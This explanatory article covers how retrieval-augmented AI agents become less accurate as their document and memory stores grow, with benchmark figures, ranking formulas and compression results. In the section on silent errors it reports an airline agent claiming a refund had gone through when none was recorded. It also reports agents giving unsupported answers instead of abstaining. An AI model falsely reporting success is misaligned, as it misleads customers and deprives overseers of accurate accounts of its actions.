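# Silent reliability loss in AI agents as their knowledge stores grow

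## Knowledge stores, retrieval and silent loss

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to search, open files and call other software, then acts on the results. Many agents handle material that their models never saw in training, such as a company's procedures or a customer's history. They look it up at run time, a method that engineers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An agent's knowledge store is everything it can retrieve from at run time, whether people added the material or the agent wrote it. The documents in the store are its corpus. Stores tend to grow after launch, and an agent can become less accurate as its store grows, even though the model has not changed and the answers read as well as before.

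The Wyoming Department of Transportation runs a chatbot over 1,128 documents, including construction specifications, design manuals and crash reports. In *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026) simulated the growth of this archive. They started a test index with the 16 documents that answer a set of 32 questions, then added other documents at random. The first ten search results contained 97.5 percent of the answer-bearing documents when the index held 54 documents, and 75 percent when it held all 1,128. Organisations do expand from a small start to a whole archive. In OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*, an undated customer story, a manager at the bank describes moving from 7,000 answerable questions to a corpus of 100,000 documents.

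### One query, step by step

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into chunks, passages that it will index and retrieve as single units. The Wyoming system splits documents at division, section and chapter headings and then divides them further by meaning, which yields 88,907 chunks. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler rule of 1,200 tokens per chunk (a token is a word or part of one), with 100 tokens of overlap between neighbours.

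When a question comes in, the retriever ranks the chunks by how well they match it. Lexical retrieval ranks by shared words. Its standard formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight than common ones, so in a transport archive "crusher" counts for far more than "safety". Dense retrieval ranks by similarity of meaning. A neural network turns each chunk and the question into vectors, or embeddings, which are lists of 3,072 numbers in the Wyoming system. The chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's rank highest. Wyoming's chatbot runs both searches in parallel and merges the results.

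The retriever then passes only the k highest-ranked chunks, known as the top k, to the reader, a language model that receives them in its prompt along with the question. The reader does not receive any chunks ranked below the cut-off. Wang and colleagues set k at five and instructed the reader to use only the supplied text and to say when that text was insufficient. The reader then produces an answer or, if the agent has the tools for it, takes an action such as issuing a refund or changing a record.

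Some agents use agentic search, which replaces the single ranking with several search steps, each depending on earlier results. One agent that Wang and colleagues tested could list folders, search for a string and open files, with up to 80 model calls per question. A string search returned at most 30 file paths, and opening a file showed only the first 8,000 characters.

A Wyoming question about safety considerations for crusher site inspections shows how retrieval goes wrong. The answer is in section 7-3 of the construction manual, a category of about 6,600 chunks. But the archive also holds about 30,900 chunks of crash and traffic reports, which are full of safety vocabulary. A search over the whole archive returned those reports instead, and the reader model answered about highway safety plans.

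In retrieval testing, the construction manual is the gold document, the one known to contain the answer. The highway safety plans are distractors, which compete with the gold document in the ranking or in the prompt without giving the right answer. Suppose the question had two gold documents, the manual and an inspection checklist, and the retriever returned five chunks, two from the manual and three from safety plans. Recall at 5, the share of gold documents that appear in the top five, is one half. Precision at 5, the share of the five results that are relevant, is two fifths. If another safety plan chunk displaces one of the manual's chunks, precision drops to one fifth and recall stays the same. If the manual's other chunk is displaced too, both drop to zero. A reader left with only safety plans can still respond properly by abstaining, which means telling the user that its sources do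 not cover crusher sites.

Precision can therefore fall a long way before the reader loses the document, as it did in Wyoming, where precision at 10 fell from 0.759 to 0.281 over the same growth. Testers also differ in what they count. Wang and colleagues report that, on their smallest corpus, BM25 retrieved at least one gold chunk for 94.7 percent of answerable questions, but every gold chunk for only 56.4 percent. Average recall of gold chunks was 75.1 percent. All three figures describe the same search results, but the 56.4 percent figure matters most for a question that needs the full set of evidence.

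### Where accuracy comes from

An agent can fail to find the right material, or find it and misread it. It can also answer correctly without it. The law of total probability puts these together:

P(correct) = P(found) × P(correct | found) + P(not found) × P(correct | not found)

The vertical bar means "given that". Wang and colleagues report figures for two systems on the same 150 questions, at their full size of 511,959 documents.

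| System | Found at least one gold document | Score when found | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, one search | 71.6% | 73.8 | 54.8 |
| File-searching agent | 39.0% | 85.9 | 36.9 |

The file-searching agent did better with what it found, but it scored lower overall because it found much less. The score also grades completeness, so it only approximates a probability. Questions where retrieval succeeded supply roughly nine tenths of each system's overall score, so the last term of the equation adds very little. That makes sense, because the corpus describes a fictional company that no model could know about from training.

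That last term is large, however, in *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026), which tested systems on 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The systems searched 4,876 passages. With two of the three embedding models, retrieval found the labelled passage for 52 or 53 percent of questions, yet 73 to 77 percent of the answers were correct. Even if the reader answered correctly every time retrieval found the labelled passage, it must also have answered at least 43 percent of the other questions correctly. Butler and Butler point out that other passages can also support an answer.

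But that cannot be the whole explanation. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether the retrieved text as a whole was enough to answer each question. When it was not, models of that time still answered correctly in 35 to 62 percent of cases. Some of those were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess correctly. In others, the model could answer without the text or supply the one fact it left out.

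P(correct | not found) affects how much accuracy an agent loses when retrieval fails. If P(found) falls and the other terms stay fixed, accuracy falls by the drop in P(found) times the gap between P(correct | found) and P(correct | not found). Suppose a reader is right 90 percent of the time when it has the document. If it is right half the time without the document, a 20-point fall in P(found) lowers accuracy by 8 points. If it is right only 5 percent of the time without it, the same fall lowers accuracy by 17 points. A test on public knowledge, which the reader may know without the document, can therefore make an agent look more reliable than it will be on a private archive. The other terms do not always stay fixed, since added distractors can also lower P(correct | found).

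### Silent errors

Some failures announce themselves. If the agent abstains, the user knows to look elsewhere, and if the search service times out, somebody sees the fault. A silent error is a wrong answer or action given without abstention, warning or system fault. For questions that the store can answer:

P(silent error) = 1 − P(correct) − P(abstention) − P(visible fault)

Two agents with the same accuracy can have very different numbers of silent errors. If each answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, one might abstain on 20 and be silently wrong on 5, while the other abstains on 2 and is silently wrong on 23.

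Whether a system declines or answers anyway when its store lacks the answer depends partly on how it is configured. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared commercial retrieval systems on questions that their stores could not answer. The systems answered anyway, from the model's own training, between 0 and 98 percent of the time, depending on their policy on when to decline. Citations are a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. On ordinary questions, one product, CustomGPT.ai, gave 64 wrong answers in 3,000, and 98 percent of the wrong answers cited sources.

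An agent's actions can also fail silently. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone through when the database holds no record of it. Advani calls this "false success" and distinguishes it from a crash, a refusal or a handoff to a person, all of which leave the matter visibly unresolved. Tools can fail this way too. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with API responses that are well formed and carry a success code but contain the wrong number. A retriever that ranks badly fails in much the same way, because it returns k chunks whether or not any of them is relevant.

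Wu (2026) defines silent failure more broadly in *When Errors Become Narratives*, a study of one personal-assistant system by its owner. The definition covers any failure whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. In one incident, a component ran in fallback mode for five days because nobody read the log that recorded it.

### Three kinds of growth

A store grows most simply when people add documents, some on unrelated subjects and some close to what is already there. A full archive rarely has the same mix of documents as a pilot collection. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a simulated company corpus that Wang and colleagues used for their tests, chat messages and e-mail outnumber curated wiki pages by an order of magnitude. Document counts can also mislead, because retrieval ranks chunks. Traffic and crash reports make up 1.9 percent of Wyoming's documents but 34.8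 percent of its chunks. A document similar to the right one is more likely to outrank it than an unrelated document is. Wang and colleagues collected 326 "traps", documents on the same subject as a gold document but with the wrong version, date or decision. They kept all the traps in every corpus size, so their measurements isolate the effect of adding ordinary background documents, whereas a real archive gains both kinds as it grows.

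A store can also gain new versions of facts it already holds. *LayerRAG-Bench* (2026) models this with a current and a superseded document for each of 80 company policies. In such a store, the search may find the current version and the answer may still be wrong. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave a small model numbered statements in which later ones replaced earlier ones. With a history of 455 statements, BM25 retrieved the newest statement for all 100 questions, so P(found) was 1, yet the model answered at most 45 percent correctly. With a second history of 2,310 statements and a separate set of 100 questions, retrieval was again complete and accuracy reached at most 69 percent. Measuring recall would not have revealed the errors in either test. Most of them came on questions where an obsolete statement appeared beside the current one. The facts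 were synthetic and often contradicted common knowledge (one made Thomas Kyd the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*), so what the model learned in training may account for part of the effect.

Agents also retrieve information from memory they write themselves. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines external memory as information held outside the model that the agent can read and update, which lets it carry facts and experience from one session to the next. Agents often search this memory the way they search documents, by ranking entries by embedding similarity and taking the top k results. Huang and colleagues warn that irrelevant results add noise and that performance can decline as the store grows unless something prunes it. Unlike a manual, which an editor may have checked, a saved note is the agent's own summary of what happened, and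 the agent can later retrieve a mistake in it and treat it as evidence.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) identifies four categories of degradation in AI agents whose model weights are frozen: compression, interference, revision and maintenance. Interference lowers accuracy because similar stored items compete with the right one, even though the right one is still stored. Interference also occurs in document archives.

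All of this may well happen to a customer-service agent in one month, as staff load manuals for new products and revise the returns policy while the agent saves notes on every caller.

### Changes in the model and in the questions

Accuracy can also change while the store stays the same, for example when the reader model or the embedding model is replaced. Butler and Butler swapped models while keeping the passages and questions fixed. Replacing OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Large with Kanon 2 Embedder raised average correctness from 76.5 to 94 percent, and replacing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reader raised it from 80.7 to 82.3 percent. Their company, Isaacus, makes Kanon 2, so the size of the gain from changing the embedding model needs independent confirmation.

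Users also change what they ask about and how they word it. When Wang and colleagues paraphrased about 150 questions over their smallest corpus, BM25 scored 63.9, compared with 81 to 82 for the original wording. The two versions were scored in separate sessions, so the gap is approximate. Lexical retrieval is vulnerable to rewording because a synonym removes the word it would have matched.

In a live system, these causes can offset each other. Suppose growth of the store cuts P(found) from 95 to 80 percent while a better reader raises P(correct | found) from 80 to 94 percent, and either reader is right one time in ten without the document. Overall accuracy stays at about 77 percent because the better reader hides a retrieval loss that would have lowered accuracy by about 10 points on its own. To attribute a change in accuracy to the store, a tester has to run the same questions through the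 same model versions on both the old store and the new one.

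## Why the right document is harder to rank first in a larger store

When the store grows but the questions, models and gold document stay the same, each added document is one more candidate for a place in the top k. In dense retrieval, the gold document's score depends only on its own vector and the question's, so an added document can push it down the ranking but never up. In BM25, added documents also change how rare each word is, which occasionally helps the gold document.

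### The arithmetic of being outranked

Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, put this into a formula. Let p be the probability that one other document, picked at random, scores higher than the gold document. That document stays below it with probability 1 − p. If the other n − 1 documents behave independently, they all stay below with probability (1 − p)^(n−1). The chance that at least one of them outranks the gold document is therefore

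P(outranked) = 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)

An agent usually reads more than one result, so the gold document is lost only when k or more others outrank it. The number that do so has a mean of λ = p(n − 1). When p is small and n is large, it closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events, which gives

P(missed) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

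With p at one in a million, the two formulas give these figures:

| Documents in the store | Gold document not ranked first | Gold document not in the top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | below 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.4% |
| 2,000,000 | 86% | 5% |
| 5,000,000 | 99% | 56% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | 97% |

In practice n counts chunks, so a store reaches these sizes sooner than its document count suggests.

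Reading five results delays the loss, but the loss is then abrupt. Real stores rarely lose recall so suddenly, because p varies from question to question. A vaguely worded question has many more rivals than one containing a rare part number. Suppose there are five equal groups of questions, with p at one in a thousand, ten thousand, a hundred thousand, a million and ten million. Average recall at 5 is then about 80 percent at 10,000 documents, 60 percent at 100,000, 40 percent at a million and 20 percent at ten million, because each group's recall drops at a different store size. If difficulty varies continuously, the steps blur into a slope of about 20 points per tenfold growth, and a store that grows by a tenth loses less than one point.

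Recall on the Wyoming archive declined in this gradual way. Subedi and colleagues also tested an index of 100 documents, between the two sizes already given, and recall at 10 was 93.8 percent. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026), a study of product search, found a comparable spread in difficulty by shortening vectors. The easiest tenth of queries reached their best recall with 32 dimensions, while the hardest tenth needed 256.

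### The MS MARCO experiment

Reimers and Gurevych tested their argument on MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing queries and 8.8 million web passages. They began with an index of the 7,433 passages labelled relevant to 6,980 queries, then added randomly chosen passages in steps until the index held the full collection. They used MRR@10, which scores a query 1 if the relevant passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to 1/10 if it comes tenth, and 0 if it comes lower. The table shows the average score, multiplied by 100.

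| Retriever | 10,000 passages | 100,000 | 1 million | 8.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 79.9 | 63.9 | 40.1 | 17.6 |
| Dense, without hard negatives | 89.0 | 71.1 | 42.2 | 17.3 |
| Dense, with hard negatives | 91.5 | 79.4 | 56.1 | 28.6 |

Training on "hard negatives", passages that a lexical search had ranked highly for a training query but nobody had labelled relevant, helped dense retrieval a good deal, but its lead over BM25 still shrank as the index grew. The better dense model's error rate, adjusted for rank, was 42 percent of BM25's on the smallest index and 87 percent on the largest. The weaker model fell just behind BM25 on the largest index. Both dense models used 768-dimensional vectors. Cutting the better model's vectors to 128 dimensions lowered its score by only about 1.2 points on both the smallest and largest indexes, far less than growing the index did.

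These figures somewhat overstate the loss. Most MS MARCO queries have a single labelled passage even where others would answer them equally well, so some of the apparent errors were good answers. Reimers and Gurevych therefore ran a second test with the index filled with random strings of lowercase letters and spaces. BM25 never ranked a string above the relevant passage. The better dense model ranked a string first for 2.1 percent of queries with 100,000 strings in the index, and for 7.0 percent with 100 million. DPR, another dense retriever of the time, ranked strings with real Wikipedia titles above the right passage on 12.1 percent of questions at the largest index size.

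The error rate rose only from 2.1 percent at 100,000 strings to 7.0 percent at 100 million, which means that p differed enormously between queries. A few queries were very vulnerable to errors, and most were nearly immune. Because the strings were independent, the formula should hold for any single query. If every query had the same p, the error rate would have reached nearly 100 percent at 100 million strings.

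### Why real embeddings do worse than the theory

To estimate p itself, Reimers and Gurevych imagined document vectors spread evenly over a sphere. The documents that outrank the gold one are then those in the cap of the sphere that lies closer to the question. If θ is the angle between the question and the gold document, and d is the number of dimensions, the cap's share of the surface is

p = ½ I((d−1)/2, ½), evaluated at sin²θ

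where I is the regularised incomplete beta function. The cap shrinks very fast as dimensions are added. For a gold document at 60 degrees from the question, p is about one in a billion with 128 dimensions and below 10^(−49) with 768. At that rate no store would ever produce an error, yet the 768-dimensional models ranked gibberish above real answers. Neural networks that embed text tend to put their vectors in a narrow cone, leaving most of the sphere empty, so an irrelevant document is far more likely to land near the question.

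The assumption that rival documents are independent also fails, because real documents come in families, such as drafts, yearly editions and forwarded e-mails. *AdaWidth* (2026) lists correlated documents, dense neighbourhoods and duplicated content as reasons why the nominal corpus size misstates the competition. The effect depends on how many results the agent reads. Suppose that, on average, one rival outranks the gold document. If rivals are independent, the chance that five or more outrank it is 0.4 percent. If they come in families of five near-copies, one family is enough to fill the top five, and the chance rises to 18 percent. Clustering helps if the agent reads only the first result, because the chance that any rival outranks the gold document falls from 63 to 18 percent.

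Some documents also compete for far more questions than others. In high-dimensional spaces, a few vectors, called hubs, tend to be among the nearest neighbours of a great many queries, while others are near almost none, a pattern known as hubness. One new hub can displace the right answers to many unrelated questions, which an average value of p does not show. At the other extreme, *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes hidden documents that cannot be the nearest neighbour of any query. This can happen when the retriever scores by dot product and vectors differ in length, because for any query, some vector on the edge of the cloud of vectors scores higher than one inside it. Scaling all vectors to equal length removes this impossibility, but a document's vector may still not be close to that of any realistic question.

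Such weak spots are partly predictable. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that off-the-shelf retrievers have blind spots for particular entities, and that simple classifiers applied to the embeddings can predict which ones.

### What newer models have changed

Caspari, Dinzinger and colleagues (2025), in *CoRECT*, repeated the growth test with four more recent embedding models and up to 100 million passages. They used 65 queries with ten relevant passages each, and kept 100 strong distractors per query in the index at every size. Recall at 100 for Snowflake V2, the best model at full scale, fell from 82 percent with 10,000 passages to 75 percent with a million and 53 percent with 100 million. Jina V3 fell from 84 to 44 percent over the same range. The models' ranking also changed with size, with Snowflake V2 moving from third on the smallest passage corpus to first on the largest. Whole documents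 were harder still, and all four models lost more than half their recall as the corpus grew from 10,000 to ten million documents.

However, the quality of Snowflake V2's first ten results barely changed as the store grew. Caspari and colleagues measured it with nDCG@10, a score that gives more credit to relevant results nearer the top. The test's design probably explains much of this. The strongest distractors were already present at the smallest size. Each query also had ten relevant passages, so the easiest few could stay at the top while the rest fell, but an agent that needs one particular passage cannot use another in its place.

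In *As We May Search* (2026), dense retrieval declined more slowly, from an nDCG@10 of 0.990 at 1,000 documents to 0.910 at 100,000, and stayed ahead of BM25 at every size tested. So the crossover that Reimers and Gurevych saw in their weaker model does not always occur.

The topic of the added documents can matter more than their number. For *FormBench*, Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch (2026) built two corpora of about a million passages each from US patents on products such as coatings, cosmetics and drugs. Both use the same questions and gold passages, but one contains random distractors and the other contains near misses from the same branch of chemistry, where the same surfactant may serve as an emulsifier in one passage and a wetting agent in the next.

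| Retriever | nDCG@10, random distractors | nDCG@10, near misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.213 | 0.009 |
| BM25 | 0.467 | 0.375 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, fine-tuned on the task | 0.484 | 0.409 |

Venugopal and colleagues attribute the commercial models' failure to crowding within the subject. A general-purpose model gives many of the passages nearly identical embeddings, and fine-tuning moved those embeddings further apart. Two features of the test make the contrast larger than it would be in practice. A language model wrote the questions from the gold passages, so their wording overlaps, which favours BM25. The near-miss corpus also includes the other chunks of each source patent, some of which may answer the question but count as wrong. Even so, a general-purpose embedding model that works on a mixed archive can fail on one full of closely related documents, and a company's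 archive of its own products is likely to be like that.

### How many dimensions a store needs

A question that needs several documents at once raises a further problem. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions a retriever needs if some query is to return each possible set of k documents. They required every member of the set to score higher than every non-member by a gap of at least 2γ. Query vectors for two different sets must then lie at least 2γ apart, and only so many points can keep that distance on a sphere of d dimensions. Counting them gives

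d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents in a store of n. With γ at 0.1 and k at 100, the minimum is 329 dimensions for 100,000 documents, 425 for a million and 521 for ten million. With k at 10 it is only 42, 52 and 61.

These minimums understate the number of dimensions needed. Weller and colleagues also optimised the vectors directly, without requiring them to represent text, and tested only whether a search could retrieve every pair of documents. With 100 documents, this took more than 18 dimensions, while the bound is 4. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions would stop being enough at about four million documents, and 4,096 at about 250 million.

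They then built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of people and what they like. Its 1,000 questions have the form "who likes X?", and each has two correct documents, drawn from a pool of 46 people. Nearly every pair in the pool is the answer to some question. Leading embedding models struggled to reach 20 percent recall at 100, while BM25 was close to perfect. Even when the corpus was cut to those 46 people, the best embedding model's recall at 2 was below 60 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 descriptions in its prompt, answered every question correctly. But BM25 depended on exact wording. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items with synonyms, its score fell by more than 89 percent, compared with 39 percent for the Qwen3 embedding model.

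LIMIT shows a real weakness, but a shortage of dimensions is probably not the main cause. The optimiser fitted the 46-person version into 12 dimensions, yet models with hundreds or thousands of dimensions still failed it. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two independent studies that also found geometry was not the main difficulty, and adds that on realistic benchmarks too, dense retrievers often perform far below what their document vectors would allow. The difficulty is learning to map a question to the right point. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the dimension needed for the best achievable embeddings grows only with the logarithm of the data size, and the bound from Weller and colleagues has the same form when k is fixed.

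Adding dimensions to embeddings helps only to a limited extent as a store grows. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) found diminishing returns from added dimensions on tasks similar to the training task. On some dissimilar tasks, larger embeddings performed worse.

### Compressed vectors and approximate indexes

Engineers also often compress the vectors in large stores to save space, which small stores don't need. They shorten the vectors or store each number less precisely. A hundred million vectors of 1,024 numbers take up about 410 gigabytes at 32 bits per number, and 13 gigabytes at one bit. Compression blurs small differences in score, which matter most when there are many documents to rank.

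Caspari and colleagues measured this directly. The most drastic form of compression reduces each number to a single bit that records whether it lies above or below a threshold. The table gives recall at 100 with a threshold of either zero or the median, whichever worked better for each model.

| Model | 10,000 passages, full precision | 10,000 passages, one bit | 100 million passages, full precision | 100 million passages, one bit |
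|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jina V3 | 83.9 | 83.4 | 44.2 | 41.4 |
| Multilingual E5 | 84.3 | 86.3 | 50.9 | 39.5 |
| Snowflake V1 | 80.3 | 78.9 | 50.9 | 32.5 |

At 10,000 passages, compression appeared harmless and even seemed to help E5. At 100 million, E5 lost 11 points and Snowflake V1 lost 18. An engineer who tested compression on the pilot corpus would have approved it for all three models. The choice of threshold also mattered. With the zero threshold, E5's recall was only 19 percent at the largest size. Milder compression did much less harm. Storing Snowflake V2's numbers at lower precision, but with more than one bit each, barely affected recall. Keeping 256 of its 768 dimensions also had little effect, but keeping only 96 caused a sharp drop, already visible at 100,000 passages.

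Approximate indexes introduce a separate loss. An exact search compares the question with every vector. To save time, many vector databases compare it with only some of them. One common design, IVF, sorts vectors into clusters and searches the few clusters nearest the question. Another, HNSW, links each vector to some of its neighbours and walks along the links towards the question. Either can miss a gold document that an exact search would have returned, so the two chances multiply:

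P(found) = P(in the exact top k) × P(the index reaches it)

If exact search would find 80 percent of gold documents and the index reaches 95 percent of those, the agent gets 76 percent. If the operator keeps the search effort fixed, the index examines a smaller share of the store as it grows. Reimers and Gurevych used exact search, as did Venugopal and colleagues, so the losses they report do not include any from the index. Many stores can avoid this loss by using exact search, which took a median of 41 milliseconds over a million documents in *As We May Search*.

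### When a larger collection gives better results

Information retrieval researchers once found that search systems did better on a larger collection. In 1997, seven research groups ran the same 50 queries over a collection of 7.5 million documents and over a 10 percent sample of it, as part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government programme for comparing search systems. Hawking, Thistlewaite and Harman (1999), in *Scaling Up the TREC Collection*, report that precision at 20, the share of the top 20 results that are relevant, was 28 to 61 percent higher on the full collection for every group. City University's system rose from 0.320 to 0.515. A standard textbook by Salton and McGill had predicted that precision would fall.

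The sample was representative, so the full collection held about ten times as many relevant documents and ten times as many irrelevant ones. A system therefore had many more good matches with which to fill its 20 places. Cormack, Lhotak and Palmer, in *Estimating Precision by Random Sampling*, derived a rule for this case: precision at k₁ in a collection of size n₁ equals precision at k₂ in one of size n₂ when (k₁ + 1)/n₁ = (k₂ + 1)/n₂. By that rule, the top 20 results from the full collection should be about as precise as the single top-ranked result from the sample. The rule predicted precision well on random subsets of another TREC collection.

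Hawking and Robertson later explained the increase with a signal detection model, which treats the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents as draws from two overlapping distributions. As the collection grows, a document needs a higher score to enter the top 20, and at higher scores a larger share of the documents is usually relevant. *The Very Large Collection and Web Tracks* (Hawking and Craswell, 2004) describes the model as a good fit to the observations. *On Document Populations and Measures of IR Effectiveness* (Robertson, 2007) shows that under reasonable assumptions, precision at a fixed cutoff approaches one as the collection grows. However, *On Retrieval Properties of Samples of Large Collections* (Madigan, Vardi and Weissman, 2003) shows that for some score distributions, precision levels off instead.

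All of this assumes that the proportion of relevant documents, which Robertson calls generality, stays constant. Reimers and Gurevych instead hold the number of relevant documents constant, so generality falls as the store grows. A single model can produce both results. Suppose relevant documents score, on average, three standard deviations above the others, and both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width.

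| Documents in the store | Relevant documents | Relevant documents in the top 10 | Share of relevant documents in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 4.0 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 9.2 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 2.2 | 22% |

The retriever is equally good in all three rows. The number of relevant results in the top ten rises from four to nine if relevant documents increase with the store, and falls to two if they do not. Even in the favourable case, any particular relevant document is less likely to appear, because there are more good matches for the same ten places.

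Whether the number of relevant documents grows with the store depends on the question. New documents relevant to "What do customers complain about most?" arrive every week, and a larger store may well lead to a better answer. "What is the refund limit on a business-class fare?" may have one correct source however large the store becomes. Robertson notes that searches for a single item do not fit the assumption of constant generality, under which the proportion of relevant documents stays the same as the collection grows.

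Successive versions of a document can make search results look better than they are. If a store holds ten yearly editions of a travel policy, the top five results can all be editions of that policy, which is perfect precision by topic, and still omit the one in force.

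## How much accuracy changes with corpus size

Wang and colleagues tested the same reader on the same 500 questions as they enlarged a simulated company archive from 1,144 documents to 511,959. The corpora were nested, with each containing the one before it, and the gold documents stayed fixed, so any change in the score comes from the added documents.

They built 28 corpora, each about 1.25 times the size of the last, and scored the main systems at eight or nine of those sizes. The smallest corpus held all 722 gold documents, the 326 traps, and 99 "lures" that resemble answers to the 20 unanswerable questions. They added the remaining documents in one fixed random order that kept the mix of chat, e-mail, tickets and other sources roughly constant. About 7.7 percent of the archive is deliberate filing noise, such as misfiled documents and near-copies with outdated facts, and each larger corpus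 included its share of this noise.

A second language model compared every answer with a reference answer. An answer that disagreed with the reference scored zero, and one that agreed scored the percentage of required facts it contained.

| Documents | BM25 | Dense retrieval | File-searching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 77.4 |
| 2,254 | 71.4 | 55.7 | 75.4 |
| 6,980 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 69.9 |
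| 21,614 | 64.9 | 44.2 | 62.6 |
| 42,587 | 61.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 36.0 | 50.9 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 |

From the smallest corpus to the largest, accuracy fell by 24 points for BM25, 28 for dense retrieval and 47 for the file-searching agent. Sampling error on the smallest corpus is about 3.5 points either way, which is too small to explain these losses but could explain the agent's narrow lead over BM25 on that corpus. A company choosing between the two after a pilot with 1,000 documents might well have picked the agent, even though its accuracy fell the most as the corpus grew.

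### Points lost per tenfold growth

Tests cover different ranges of size, so comparing them requires a rate. Because scores tend to fall by similar amounts each time the corpus multiplies, a natural choice is the loss per tenfold growth:

loss per tenfold = (score on small corpus − score on large corpus) / log₁₀(large size / small size)

BM25 lost 24.2 points over 2.65 tenfold increases in corpus size, or about 9 points per tenfold, and dense retrieval lost about 11. Both rates were fairly steady. BM25 lost 9.5 points per tenfold up to 131,876 documents and 8.0 beyond that, while dense retrieval lost 10.7 and then 10.4. The arithmetic of ranking suggests that a mixture of easy and hard questions produces this kind of even slope. The gap between 9 and 11 may be sampling error, but dense retrieval started lower, so it lost a larger share of its initial score, 49 percent compared with 32 percent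 for BM25.

At 9 points per tenfold increase in corpus size, accuracy falls about 2.7 points with each doubling. If the store doubles every year, accuracy would fall 9 points in a little over three years.

The file-searching agent lost about 13 points of accuracy per tenfold increase in corpus size up to 131,876 documents, and 34 points per tenfold increase beyond that. Part of the reason is its limit of 80 model calls per question. The agent ran out of calls on fewer than 7 percent of questions with 42,587 documents, 15 percent with 131,876, and 31 percent with the full corpus. But its accuracy also fell on questions it finished within the limit, so raising the limit would recover only part of the loss.

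The overall scores also average over large differences between types of question. With 42,587 documents, BM25 scored higher on average, but the agent scored 56 to BM25's 27 on questions that require a complete set of facts. BM25 did better on unanswerable questions. Reader models that received a single set of search results declined to answer when the evidence was missing, while the agent sometimes kept searching and then gave an unsupported answer.

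Wang and colleagues also tested graph-based systems, which extract people, things and relationships from the documents before anyone asks a question. The score of the best one, HippoRAG 2, fell from 66.2 to 41.0 as the corpus grew to 131,876 documents, a loss of about 12 points for each tenfold increase in size. Another system, LightRAG, failed visibly. It could not scale past 2,254 documents because the processing needed to build its graph grew faster than the corpus. Wang and colleagues estimate that LightRAG would need about 102 billion tokens of model processing for the full archive.

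These rates come from one synthetic corpus. Its questions share distinctive words with the gold documents, which helps BM25. Wang and colleagues tested reworded questions only on the two smallest corpora, so it is unknown how fast BM25 declines on them in larger ones. The dense results come from one small embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and a stronger model could start higher or decline more slowly. The scoring is less of a concern because a second judge model agreed with 96.2 percent of the verdicts on whether an answer matched the reference.

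### The Wyoming growth experiment

Subedi and colleagues ran a similar but much smaller test on real documents from the Wyoming archive. They measured retrieval of the same 16 gold documents at seven corpus sizes. At each intermediate size, they repeated the test with five random selections of added documents.

| Documents | Precision at 10 | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.831 | 1.000 |
| 54 | 0.759 | 0.975 |
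| 100 | 0.672 | 0.938 |
| 200 | 0.559 | 0.931 |
| 400 | 0.472 | 0.906 |
| 700 | 0.358 | 0.838 |
| 1,128 | 0.281 | 0.750 |

Precision fell at every step. Recall held up longer and then dropped faster, losing 7 points between 54 and 400 documents and nearly 16 between 400 and 1,128. Over the whole range, recall fell by about 17 points for each tenfold increase in documents, close to twice the loss in BM25's answer score in the company archive.

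With 32 questions, however, each accounts for about three percentage points of recall. If recall is treated as a simple proportion, a measured value of 0.750 is compatible with a true value from about 0.58 to 0.87. The experiment also used dense retrieval alone, with the open model BGE-M3, whereas the deployed chatbot combines dense and lexical search. It tested only retrieval and did not generate answers at each corpus size, so the fall in precision does not establish a fall in correct answers. The abstract of the paper's first version reported accuracy falling from 75 percent to below 40 percent, but the revised abstract omits that claim.

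Subedi and colleagues call the underlying problem "vector search dilution" and define a measure for it. Suppose a question belongs to one category of documents, such as the design manual. Let P(global) be the share of top results from that category when the search covers the whole archive, and P(scoped) the same share when the search covers only that category. Dilution is then

δ = 1 − P(global) / P(scoped)

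A search confined to one category returns only results from that category, so P(scoped) is close to 1 and δ is roughly the share of results in an unrestricted search that come from other categories. If five of the ten results for a design question come from other categories, δ is about 0.5. Average dilution was 0.53 for the design manual, which has 1,405 chunks, and 0.10 for the construction manual, which has 6,641.

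The measure is coarse because any chunk from the right category counts as a good result. A search that returns ten chunks from the wrong year's manual has a δ of zero. A low average can also hide individual failures. For example, the crusher question belonged to the construction manual but retrieved highway safety reports.

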